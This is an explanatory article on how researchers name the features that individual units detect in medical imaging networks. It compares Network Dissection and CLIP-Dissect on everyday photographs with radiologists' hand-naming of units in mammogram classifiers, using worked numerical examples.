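# Naming what individual neurons detect in medical imaging networks, and how this differs from natural images

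## What a unit is, and what there is to name it with

Unit naming, in medical imaging, is the practice of attaching a word or phrase that a clinician would recognise, such as "calcification" or "pleural effusion", to one small internal component of a neural network. Most of these networks are convolutional neural networks, a family of image models. According to *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018), this family has dominated computer vision since 2012 and has since spread into radiology. A developer trains such a network on images with known answers ("normal", "benign", "malignant"), adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match. The developer doesn't specify that it should look for calcium deposits or fluid around a lung, but some of its components come to respond to such things anyway. Researchers want to know which components respond to which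 things.

Researchers first developed methods for naming units using everyday photographs, where almost anyone can recognise a lamp or a dog and outline it. In a mammogram, the pattern may be half a millimetre wide, and describing it requires specialist vocabulary. Few people can recognise such patterns, and those who can have little time to label them.

### From an image to a single number

A computer represents a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer holds a set of kernels, which are small grids of learned numbers, typically 3 × 3. The layer slides each kernel across the image. At every position it multiplies each kernel number by the brightness value underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, and a rule called ReLU replaces its negative values with zero. The resulting grid is called an activation map, and it shows where in the image the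 kernel's pattern occurs and how strongly.

A kernel with 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight cells around it is a crude detector of bright specks. Over an even patch of tissue with brightness 100, it gives 8 × 100 − 8 × 100 = 0. Centred on a single pixel of brightness 200 against the same background, it gives 8 × 200 − 8 × 100 = 800. Centred one pixel to the side, it gives 8 × 100 − (7 × 100 + 200) = −100, which ReLU turns into zero. The activation map is therefore zero everywhere except at the bright pixel.

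A convolutional layer applies many kernels and produces one map, or channel, for each. Each channel is a unit. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) calls a channel a "neuron", and other papers call it a "filter". *DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a study of mammogram classifiers, prefers "unit" because it avoids confusion with biological cells. The network in that study had 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer alone. The target network is the one whose units somebody wants to name.

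Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's maps as its input, so a unit's depth affects what it can respond to. A value in the first layer depends on a patch 3 pixels wide, and a value in a second 3 × 3 layer depends on a patch 5 pixels wide. Networks also shrink their maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. After one such step, a value in a third 3 × 3 layer depends on a patch 10 pixels wide. A deep kernel adds up earlier detections instead of brightness, so it can respond to an arrangement of edges or specks that no 3 × 3 patch could contain.

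*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) showed how units change from layer to layer in a network trained on 1.3 million photographs. Units in the second layer responded to corners and edges, and units in the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had units for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had units for whole keyboards and dogs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured a similar progression. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers of the networks it compared, and more detectors of objects and their parts emerged in the fifth. For this reason, Wu and colleagues studied the final convolutional layer, where they were most likely to find units that detect something a radiologist has a word for.

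To compare a unit's response across thousands of images, researchers reduce each activation map to one number. Oikarinen and Weng take the mean over all positions, though their method allows any other summary, while Wu and colleagues take the maximum. This choice can change which images rank highest when the feature of interest is small. Suppose a map has 1,000 positions. In one mammogram, a tight cluster of specks produces an activation of 10 at four positions and zero everywhere else, so the maximum is 10 and the mean is 0.04. In another, a faint haze produces 0.1 at every position, so the maximum and the mean are both 0.1. Ranking by maximum puts the cluster first by a factor of a hundred, but ranking by mean puts the haze first.

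### What a name claims

The probing set is the collection of images that researchers run through the target network to record what each unit responds to. A unit's top-activating images are the ones that activate it most strongly, and most naming methods start from them. With such examples, participants in the experiments of *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) could match both the low-level patterns of early layers and the high-level patterns of late layers. Real images mostly helped them more than synthetic images made to show what a unit responds to.

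To name a unit "calcification" is to claim that, across images like those in the probing set, its activation is high when calcifications are present and low when they are absent. The unit can fit this name even if the network's output doesn't depend on calcifications.

The gap is easiest to see in the arithmetic of the last step. Many classifiers end by adding up the final activation maps, with one weight for each pair of unit and possible answer. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, write the score for an answer $c$ as

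$$S_c=\sum_k w_{k,c}\sum_{x,y}A_k(x,y)$$

where $A_k(x,y)$ is the value of unit $k$'s map at position $(x,y)$ and $w_{k,c}$ is that unit's weight for the answer. Say the speck unit's map adds up to 50 on some mammogram. With a weight of 0.2 for "malignant" it raises the malignant score by 10, with a weight of −0.2 it lowers the score by 10, and with a weight of zero it does nothing at all. "Calcification" would be an equally correct name in each case. Wu and colleagues therefore kept a separate measure, influence, which is a unit's maximum activation on an image times its weight for the answer in question.

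Experiments on everyday photographs support this. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a picture of a car and recorded how the units and the output changed. The strongest unit in the top layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's answer was most sensitive to the wheel. Other researchers switch units off and measure the change in accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single unit seldom lowers overall accuracy much but significantly lowers accuracy on a few classes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examined a classifier of scenes such as ski resorts. Removing the 20 units most important to a class, out of 512 in the layer, reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, near chance. Removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%. Single units can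 therefore matter a great deal, but a removal experiment is needed to find out which ones matter and for what.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks with an extra loss term that discouraged class selectivity, meaning how much a unit's response differs between classes. In one network they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and in another, accuracy rose by over 2%. Responding to one class is not quite the same as responding to one nameable pattern, so I would not apply the result directly to units that detect calcifications. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that a unit with a clean, nameable response must be necessary to the network.

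A name also differs from a heatmap, the coloured overlay that many readers will have seen on a medical image. A common kind, the class activation map, uses the same ingredients as the score above but leaves out the sum over positions:

$$\mathrm{CAM}_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_{k,c}\,A_k(x,y)$$

The resulting heatmap has one number per position, for one image and one answer, and combines the contributions of all the units. It shows where in this mammogram the evidence for "malignant" lies, but not what that evidence is. A bright area over a cluster of specks looks the same whether the contributing units respond to calcium, to the edge of a mass or to dense tissue that happens to be there. The heatmap is also blurry, since software has to stretch a small map to the size of the image. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) adds that heatmaps do badly with breast density, which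 is a property of the whole breast. A unit's name describes what the unit responds to across many images, but doesn't tell a reader where to look in the next one. Laying a named unit's activation map over an image gives the reader both a location and a description of what the unit responds to.

### The images and the reports

Three kinds of image recur in this field. A chest X-ray is a greyscale projection of the whole chest, in which air-filled lung looks dark and bone or fluid looks pale. An effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, typically shows as a pale area at the bottom of the lung. A mammogram is an X-ray of the compressed breast, and a screening examination normally consists of two views of each breast. Calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium, appear on a mammogram as bright specks. Most are harmless, but some shapes and arrangements are associated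 with cancer. A dermoscopic photograph shows a magnified patch of skin in colour, taken through a handheld lens with its own light. Colour matters as much as shape in these images.

Chest X-rays and mammograms usually come with a radiologist's written report, which makes them attractive to anyone looking for words. Dermoscopic photographs in research collections more often come with just a diagnosis. Chest X-ray reports are largely free prose. Mammography has a standard vocabulary and assessment scale, BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), and the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) also fixes the order of a report: indication, comparison with earlier examinations, technique, breast density, findings, assessment, management. An invented example:

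> Indication: recalled from screening for calcifications in the left breast. Comparison: mammogram of two years ago. Technique: standard views of both breasts, magnified views of the left. Breast density: heterogeneously dense, which may obscure small masses. Findings: grouped fine pleomorphic calcifications in the upper outer left breast, new since the earlier examination. No mass. Vascular calcifications in the right breast. Assessment: category 4B, moderate suspicion for malignancy. Management: tissue diagnosis.

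The report uses several kinds of words. In the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), "fine pleomorphic" describes particles that are irregular, vary in size and shape, and are usually under 0.5 mm across. "Grouped" describes their arrangement, generally at least five within a centimetre. "4B" is a judgement that the chance of cancer is above 10% and at or below 50%, and the radiologist may have used the earlier mammogram to reach it. "New" depends entirely on that earlier mammogram, so no unit that receives only today's image could respond to it. The report also contains the word "mass" although the patient has none, and such negations and hedges cause trouble for any method that learns from reports. The text also doesn't mark which pixels it describes.

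The vocabulary changes over time. The 2025 manual drops "popcorn-like" and "punctate" as descriptors of calcifications, folds "dystrophic" into "coarse", and replaces "milk of calcium" with "layering", partly to describe what the radiologist sees rather than the process presumed to cause it. A list of names compiled from older reports will contain words that a radiologist trained on the new manual has no reason to use, even though the calcifications look the same.

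### Putting pictures and words in one space

The newer naming methods use a vision-language model to measure how well a phrase fits an image. The best-known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which has one encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and another that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Oikarinen and Weng describe how training takes a batch of image-text pairs, raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) between each image and its own text, and lowers it between that image and the other texts. In a batch of four pairs, training raises four similarities and lowers twelve. After many batches, matching images and texts have similar vectors, and one can compare an image with a phrase that never accompanied it. CLIP learned from general images and captions. Medical versions learn from scans and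 reports, and Mammo-CLIP, for example, trained on mammograms. A vision-language model used for naming is called a labelling model. It is usually a different network from the target network, and there are things it fails to recognise.

The concept set is the list of words or phrases from which a method must choose a name. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit which matches an understandable concept will still score poorly if that concept is missing from their data. The failure is harder to notice when a method always returns its best match. If the concept set contains only common English words, such a method might name a unit that detects specks on a dark background "stars".

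### Names for a unit that fires on bright specks

Suppose a unit in the last layer of a mammogram classifier responds most strongly to images full of bright specks. Quite a few names with different meanings would fit those images.

| Possible name | What has to be true of the unit |
|---|---|
| bright spots | Any small bright thing drives it, including a metal clip left by a biopsy |
| calcification | Calcium deposits of all kinds drive it, and clips do not |
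| fine pleomorphic calcifications | Small irregular particles drive it, and coarse or rod-like ones do not |
| grouped calcifications | Clusters drive it, and the same particles scattered through the breast do not |
| vascular calcifications | Only the parallel tracks of calcium along blood vessels drive it |
| suspicious calcifications | It responds to the kinds that worry radiologists, whatever they look like |

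Published names cover much of this range. The experts in Wu and colleagues' study called one unit "malignant pleomorphic calcifications" and another "benign vascular calcifications". *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) lists one unit as "calcifications, innumerable" and another as "high density area, large calcifications". The latter unit may detect a single pattern, or it may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The five names that Salahuddin and colleagues' automatic method ranked highest for one unit all contained the word "calcification", and the five images that most activated the unit did show multiple calcifications.

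Five images full of calcifications are good evidence against "stars". They are much weaker evidence for "calcification" over "bright spots", or for "fine pleomorphic" over "grouped", because fine pleomorphic calcifications often come in groups and a single picture can fit both names. The entries in the right-hand column of the table separate the names, and most of them concern images to which the unit should *not* respond. If the probing set contains no biopsy clips, top-activating images are not enough to distinguish a calcification unit from a bright-spot unit.

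## How units are named on everyday photographs: Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect

Researchers who name units in medical networks have mostly adapted two methods developed on everyday photographs. Network Dissection (2017) compares outlines of known things with the places in an image where a unit responds. CLIP-Dissect (2022) needs no outlines and instead uses CLIP to compare words with the images that activate a unit. Both methods calculate a name and a score for it, so nobody has to look at a unit's top-activating images and guess what it detects.

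### Network Dissection: comparing a unit with outlines

Bau and colleagues score each unit by how well it outlines one kind of thing. They needed images with many kinds of things outlined, so they merged five existing datasets into Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset). It has 1,197 concepts, listed as 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to two categories. Objects, parts and materials have pixel outlines, while a scene or texture label covers the whole image. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

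The method then works through each unit in four steps.

1. Run every Broden image through the target network, collect the unit's activation at every position, and find the value that only the top 0.5% exceed. Each unit gets its own threshold, since one unit's activations may run up to 3 and another's up to 300.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image, filling the gaps by interpolation, and mark every pixel above the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
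3. Compare the unit's mask with the mask of every concept.
4. Name the unit after the concept with the best match, and count it as a detector if the match exceeds 0.04.

The measure in the third step is intersection over union. Write $M_k(x)$ for the mask of unit $k$ on image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ for the mask of concept $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

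Suppose a unit's mask covers 40 pixels, the mask for "lamp" covers 60, and they share 20. Together they cover 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 pixels, so the IoU is 20/80 = 0.25. Network Dissection sums the shared and combined areas over many images before dividing, so responses outside the lamps lower the IoU. If the same unit also marks 20 pixels of a cat in a photograph with no lamp, the combined area grows to 100 and the IoU falls to 0.20. A person who looks only at the top-activating images could easily miss the unit's response to the cat.

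*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and notes that the original paper doesn't explain it. Bau and colleagues do report that other cut-offs leave the ranking of networks unchanged. This supports their comparisons between networks, but not the name of any particular unit.

To interpret an IoU of 0.04, we can assume for simplicity that the sums run over every image, although the paper leaves out images that have no label of the concept's category. A unit's mask then covers about 0.5% of all pixels. If the mask fell at random with respect to a concept, its IoU would be about 0.005 at most, so 0.04 is at least eight times chance. But if the concept covers 5% of all pixels, a unit reaches 0.04 with 42% of its mask on the concept, which leaves more than half of its strongest responses somewhere else. A unit with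 its whole mask inside that concept would reach 0.5/5 = 0.10.

The size of the concept therefore limits how high the score can be. Under the same simplification, a concept that covers less than 0.02% or more than 12.5% of all pixels can't reach 0.04, even with the best possible overlap between the concept and the unit's mask. Lamps and buses are well within those limits. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report IoUs above 0.25 for the best bus and airplane detectors in two deep networks. Specks of calcium half a millimetre wide could well fall below the lower limit.

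### What Network Dissection found

Bau and colleagues checked their automatic names on AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognise scenes. Crowd workers saw 15 image patches per unit and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The check covered only units for which people had already written a valid description. Workers accepted 37% of the automatic names in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of the names people had written.

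Zhou and colleagues break these figures down by type of concept. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the automatic names for object units but only 39% for texture units. They accepted 96% of the human-written names for the same texture units, so people could describe the textures, and the problem was either the method or Broden's 47 texture words. This matters for radiology, where many findings look more like textures than objects.

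The best-known experiment in the original paper tested whether it makes sense to name single units. Earlier work had suggested that a random mixture of units is as easy to interpret as a single one. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and saw a clear drop in both. They also retrained the upper layers of one network on top of the rotated units, and its accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without a rotation.

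Single units in these networks match human concepts far more often than arbitrary mixtures of units do, but classification doesn't require this match. Two networks can be equally accurate even when one has many nameable units and the other has few, so a shortage of good names isn't evidence that a classifier works badly.

The training task also affects which names appear. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more distinct detectors than those trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, because its input had no colour.

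Retraining also changes the names. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 object classes, and retrained it on scenes. Only 139 of the 256 units in its fifth layer kept their concept. One unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. When a unit changed, its old and new concepts often had some visual similarity, such as a shape or a texture, but anyone who adapts a photograph network to X-rays still has to name its units again.

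### CLIP-Dissect: comparing a unit with words

To add a concept to Network Dissection, someone has to outline it in a set of new images. Oikarinen and Weng's method, CLIP-Dissect, removes this step. It needs a target network, a set of unlabeled probing images, and a text file of concepts. The images and concepts can come from different sources. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words as concepts unless a test required a different set.

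CLIP-Dissect first uses CLIP to turn every probing image and every word into a vector. It then takes the inner product of each image vector with each word vector, giving a matrix $P$ with one row per image and one column per word. The target network processes the same images, and for each unit the method records one number per image, normally the mean of the activation map. These numbers form the unit's activation vector. The method compares this vector with every column of $P$ and returns the word whose column fits best.

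Oikarinen and Weng got much better results comparing them with a score they call SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information) than with cosine similarity, the obvious choice. Cosine similarity does badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the unit. The hard version of the score, WPMI, is easier to understand, so it comes first here.

Each row of $P$ becomes a set of probabilities:

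$$p(t\mid x)=\frac{e^{aP_{x,t}}}{\sum_s e^{aP_{x,s}}}$$

Here $P_{x,t}$ is the entry for image $x$ and word $t$, the sum runs over every word $s$ in the concept set, and the constant $a$ controls how strongly the best-fitting words stand out. For one image the probabilities add up to 1, so the words compete. If the concept set contains both "spider web" and "cobweb", the two will split the probability that either would have had alone. The score of word $t$ for unit $k$ is

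$$\mathrm{score}(t,k)=\sum_{x\in B_k}\log p(t\mid x)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

$B_k$ is the set of the unit's top-activating images. The first term is the logarithm of the product of the word's probabilities on those images, so it is high when the word fits all of them. The second term subtracts a base rate, $p(t)$, with a weight $\lambda$. The method estimates the base rate by averaging the same product over all units in the layer, so it is high for words that fit the top images of units in general.

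In this invented example, a unit has three top-activating images and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Word | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Product | Base rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider web | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | log 1.6 ≈ 0.47 |
| outdoors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.4 | log 0.25 ≈ −1.39 |

"Outdoors" fits the three images slightly better than "spider web", but it also fits the top images of most other units in the layer, so it does little to distinguish this one. "Spider web" therefore gets the higher score, as it does for any weight $\lambda$ above about 0.11.

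The base rate can't distinguish the right word from wrong words that are equally rare. "Spider" might have the same base rate as "spider web", and most photographs of webs have a spider in them. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit that existing methods named "spider" or "garden spider", although it responded only weakly to generated pictures of spiders and strongly to pictures of webs. The paper's remedy, which builds on an earlier method called FALCON, is to add similar images that do not activate the unit.

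The hard version has another weakness. Someone has to decide in advance how many images belong in $B_k$, and one odd image among them can sink a good word. SoftWPMI replaces the yes-or-no membership with a probability:

$$\mathrm{score}(t,k)=\sum_{x}\log\bigl(1+p(x\in B_k)\,(p(t\mid x)-1)\bigr)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

The sum now runs over all probing images, and $p(x\in B_k)$ is the chance that image $x$ belongs among the unit's examples. If that chance is 0, the bracket equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and the image has no effect. If the chance is 1, the bracket equals $p(t\mid x)$, as in the hard version. The base rate is again an average over the layer's units, computed with the soft product instead of the hard one.

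Oikarinen and Weng set the chance at 0.998 for the unit's strongest image, lower it steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to 0 for the rest. The small drop from 0.998 to 0.97 has a large effect. If a word has a probability of 0.0001 on one of the images, the hard version multiplies the word's product by 0.0001. The soft version multiplies it by about 0.002 if the image is the unit's strongest and by about 0.03 if it is the hundredth. A poor fit therefore lowers the product much less when the image is far down the list than when it is at the top.

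### What CLIP-Dissect found

Output units, unlike hidden units, have official names to check against. The output unit for "sea lion", for example, should be named "sea lion". Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the output units of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 class names as the concept set. With SoftWPMI, the method gave exactly the right name to 95.0% of output units, compared with 87.0% with WPMI and 15.9% with cosine similarity.

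CLIP-Dissect correctly named 58.05% of the 267 output units in a scene classifier whose names appear in Broden, compared with 43.82% for Network Dissection, although only Network Dissection had access to Broden's labels. CLIP-Dissect also named the units in five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection needed more than four hours.

Output units are easy to name because training pushes each one towards a single named class. The evidence that names fit hidden units is weaker. Two evaluators looked at ten top-activating images for each of 500 randomly chosen units and gave the names an average score of 0.655, where 1 means that a name fits most of the images. In a larger crowd study, the names averaged 3.57 out of 5. Names drawn at random from the concept set still averaged 2.61, so a score near the middle of the scale is little evidence that a name fits.

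*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) classes this crowd study and the one by Bau and colleagues as roughly measuring recall. Both test whether the name fits the images that activate the unit most, but not whether other images that fit the name also activate it. Oikarinen and Weng noticed part of this problem. When they sampled from the top 0.1% of a unit's images, the names usually fitted, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed rather different things.

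CLIP-Dissect reduces each activation map to one number, which discards the location of the response and causes some of its mistakes. In the first layer of one network, it gave the name "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes and "underwater" to a unit that probably detects blue. It completely missed that a third unit responds to white backgrounds.

CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units in ResNet-50 even when the probing images came from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds. This works because CLIP-Dissect compares every image with every word, and some pictures without a dog match a breed's name better than others do. Network Dissection can't do this, because a concept missing from the images always has an IoU of 0. CLIP-Dissect's ability is useful, but it also means that the method can name something that appears in none of the images, so a reader who checks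 the top-activating images won't find it.

### Improvements since 2022

Later methods have tried to improve the vocabulary, the scoring and the outlines. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on a fixed concept set. A language model proposes a name, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the target network processes the pictures. The method records the unit's mean activation on a scoreboard, which the language model uses to propose the next name. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general name that covers the best three. One unit was first named "pool table" but responded more strongly to "weightlifting". On average, about a quarter of the names LINE found were missing from the predefined vocabularies.

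Zaigrajew and colleagues (2026) report the AUC, which here is the chance that a unit responds more strongly to a picture generated from its name than to an ordinary control picture. For ResNet-50, LINE's names averaged 0.97 and CLIP-Dissect's 0.87. That gap may be overstated, because Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, ran the same benchmark on a different sample of units from the same layer and got 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect. LINE also chooses its names by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit, which is close to what the benchmark measures. Its advantage looks more reliable on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, where LINE scored 0.94 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.74 in the 2026 study and 0.78 in the 2024 one.

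Linear Explanations describes a unit with a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × "dog" + 2 × "cat", instead of a single word, which suits polysemantic units. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers which images contained a named concept, then measured how well the answers tracked a unit's activation over the whole probing set, including weak responses. Linear Explanations performed best overall, ahead of recent methods that use language models. LINE is newer than that study, and its own main comparison doesn't include Linear Explanations, so it is unclear which of the two is better.

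Bouanani and colleagues directly tested how much the concept set matters. They generated pictures from each unit's name and measured the unit's average response as a share of its maximum on real images. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's names reached 31.1%. A new contrastive scoring method raised this to 34.4% with the same concept set. Keeping CLIP-Dissect's scoring but adding candidate names that an image-describing model had written for the units gave 36.4%, or 38.9% if that model also received contrastive images. The deeper ResNet-101 showed the same pattern. In these networks, better candidate names improved CLIP-Dissect's results more than the new scoring method did, which is encouraging for anyone writing a medical concept set.

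A 2020 version of Network Dissection replaced the outlines drawn by people with those from a segmentation model, a network that outlines things in images, but it could only use concepts that model had learned. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses newer segmentation models that accept text descriptions, including ones absent from their training. Its method can also name logical combinations of concepts.

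Outlines may still help make names more stable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) ran both original methods on ResNet-50 with 100 random resamples of the data. CLIP-Dissect gave more diverse and more abstract names, and sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection missed. Network Dissection seems to have been more stable, and the paper suggests that its use of location may be the reason.

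### What the two methods take for granted

Network Dissection depends on masks that are easy to make. Bau and colleagues could build Broden because five labelled datasets already existed and almost anybody can outline an everyday object such as a bus. They dropped any concept with fewer than ten example images. Segmentation models that take text prompts reduce the labelling work, but only for things they can already find.

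Both methods need many varied images. When Oikarinen and Weng probed ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet photographs, the share of output units named correctly fell from 95.0% to 46.2%. SoftWPMI also uses 100 images to score names for each unit, however few of them show the pattern the unit detects. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so at least half of the 100 must come from other classes, but the method still named most output units correctly. If only five images in a probing set show a rare finding, the other 95 will show something else, and words that fit those images will score higher.

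Using the base rate also assumes that the units in a layer respond to different things. On photographs, different units respond to dogs, wheels and water, so a word that fits most units is probably too vague. In a mammogram classifier, many units might respond to dense tissue, which would give "dense tissue" a high base rate. That label could then lose to a less accurate one, even for a unit it describes correctly.

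Both methods name units in everyday English. Broden reduces every concept to an English word and ignores distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", which radiologists routinely include in their reports. CLIP-Dissect's default list contains only single common words, so it can't produce the label "fine pleomorphic calcifications". The list is a text file and easy to replace, but whoever replaces it has to know which terms to include.

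CLIP-Dissect also depends on how well its labelling model covers the domain. Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method may fail on tasks that need highly specific knowledge, such as those involving astronomical images, and suggest using a CLIP-like model trained for the domain instead. If the labelling model can't distinguish a calcification from a biopsy clip, the matrix columns for the two phrases will be nearly identical, and no scoring formula can separate them.

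## Radiologists naming units by hand in mammogram classifiers

Work on naming units in mammogram classifiers began in 2018, before CLIP existed. A group of computer scientists and breast imaging specialists had a dataset with outlines of lesions, but not of the blood vessels, muscle and ordinary tissue that a unit might also respond to. They therefore used only the part of Network Dissection that finds a unit's top-activating images and highlights where it responds, and asked experts to name the units.

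### The first survey

The group's first study, *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, used the Digital Database for Screening Mammography (DDSM), which contains 2,500 examinations, each with two images of each breast. Each image has an overall label, such as "normal" or "cancerous", and each lesion has an outline, a rating of how subtle it is, and a few keywords describing it.

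The researchers retrained four networks, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, on mammograms from DDSM. Processing whole mammograms needed too much memory, so the researchers cut each one into overlapping patches. They labeled a patch positive if it contained at least 30% of a cancerous lesion, or if such a lesion covered at least 30% of the patch. They labeled every other patch negative, even if it showed a benign lesion.

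The networks' AUC, the chance that a positive patch scores higher than a negative one, ranged from 0.863 for AlexNet to 0.893 for VGG-16. Another version of the paper adds that Inception-v3, another of the networks, detected 68% of positive patches while wrongly flagging 2% of negative ones. The training labels marked only whether a patch showed cancer, so any unit that responded to calcifications learned to do so without a label for them.

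The final layers had far too many units for a full review, so the survey listed 40 to 50 units from one network. Some were chosen because all or most of their top-activating patches contained cancer, and the rest were chosen at random. The readers were two radiologists who specialised in breast imaging and one medical physicist, all co-authors of the paper. For each unit, they saw several patches with the activating region highlighted, and they could open a page with more patches and the whole mammogram each patch came from. They were asked whether the images showed "recognizable phenomena", what these were, and how they related to breast cancer.

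Readers answered in their own words, and the researchers compared the answers with BI-RADS afterwards. They did this for 134 units across the four networks and published ten as examples:

| BI-RADS category | Experts' name for the unit | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, margin | masses with spiculated edge | Inception-v3 |
| Mass | advanced cancers | VGG-16 |
| Calcification | calcifications, innumerable | VGG-16 |
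| Calcification, associated features | calcifications, nearby tissue distortions | VGG-16 |
| Calcification, mass | calcification adjacent to masses | ResNet-152 |
| Associated features | architectural distortion | ResNet-152 |
| Associated features | structure close to nipple | AlexNet |
| Breast composition | fatty breast texture | ResNet-152 |
| Breast composition | high density area, large calcifications | AlexNet |
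| None | pectoralis muscle | VGG-16 |

A spiculated mass has thin lines radiating from its edge, which often suggests cancer. In architectural distortion, the tissue looks pulled out of its usual pattern, without a clear mass. All four networks had units for advanced cancers, large benign masses and several kinds of obvious calcification.

One unit detected the pectoralis, a chest muscle visible at the edge of many mammograms. The researchers found no BI-RADS category for this muscle, so a method that had to choose among those categories would have mislabeled the unit. Asking experts avoided this problem because they could write down what they saw.

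"Advanced cancers" is a less useful name because it gives a diagnosis without specifying the visual pattern. A unit that responds to large white areas and one that responds to spiculated edges could both have advanced cancers in all their top-activating patches. These networks learned to detect cancer, so the name probably fits many of their units to some degree.

The readers couldn't name every unit cleanly. Some had no clear connection with breast cancer and looked spurious to the researchers, and others seemed to mix several things, such as masses and calcifications. The paper doesn't report how many units were of either kind or how many the readers looked at in total, so the 134 units don't give a success rate. The researchers planned to study the spurious-looking units further, in case some detect signs of cancer that clinicians don't yet use.

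### DeepMiner: from named units to an explanation

In DeepMiner, also from 2018, Wu and colleagues used the names to explain individual classifications. They retrained ResNet-152 to sort DDSM patches into normal, benign and malignant, with AUCs of 0.838, 0.802 and 0.872. This time they chose units for review by influence (maximum activation times class weight). For each class they took the 20 units most often influential, 60 in total, or about 3% of the layer.

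By one measure, the network relied heavily on these few units. Wu and colleagues listed the eight most influential units for every test image. The 20 units chosen for the malignant class filled 76% of the places on that class's lists. The figures were 70% for benign and 59% for normal.

A radiologist and a medical physicist then reviewed dozens of top-activating patches for each of the 60 units. At least one of them recognised a nameable medical phenomenon in 45 units. The published examples include "spiculation", "masses with smooth edges" and "edge of a mass with circumscribed margins". The last two may describe much the same thing, since "circumscribed" is the BI-RADS word for a sharply defined edge. Experts can name anything in free text, but they can also give similar units different names.

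To explain the classification of a new mammogram, DeepMiner works through four steps.

1. It runs the whole mammogram through the network. Wu and colleagues removed the averaging step near the end, so the network accepts a full image and returns a map of probabilities for each class.
2. It reports the predicted class and draws the class activation map for it.
3. It ranks the units by their influence on that class and keeps the top eight.
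4. It looks up the experts' names for those eight and shows the activation maps of up to five named units, each with its name.

Suppose the network predicts "malignant", and three units have these invented values:

| Unit | Maximum activation | Weight for "malignant" | Influence | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | spiculation |
| B | 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | none |
| C | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 | vascular calcifications |

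The explanation shows "spiculation" and "vascular calcifications" but omits unit B, which has more influence than unit C. This must happen often in practice, because unreviewed units fill 24% of the top-eight places for the malignant class, and the experts couldn't name some of the units they did review.

Influence also differs from a unit's contribution to the score because it uses the maximum of the activation map, while the classifier was trained on the average. Ranking by influence therefore favours units that respond strongly to something small. This suits calcifications, but it may rank a unit for dense tissue lower even when that unit determined the classification.

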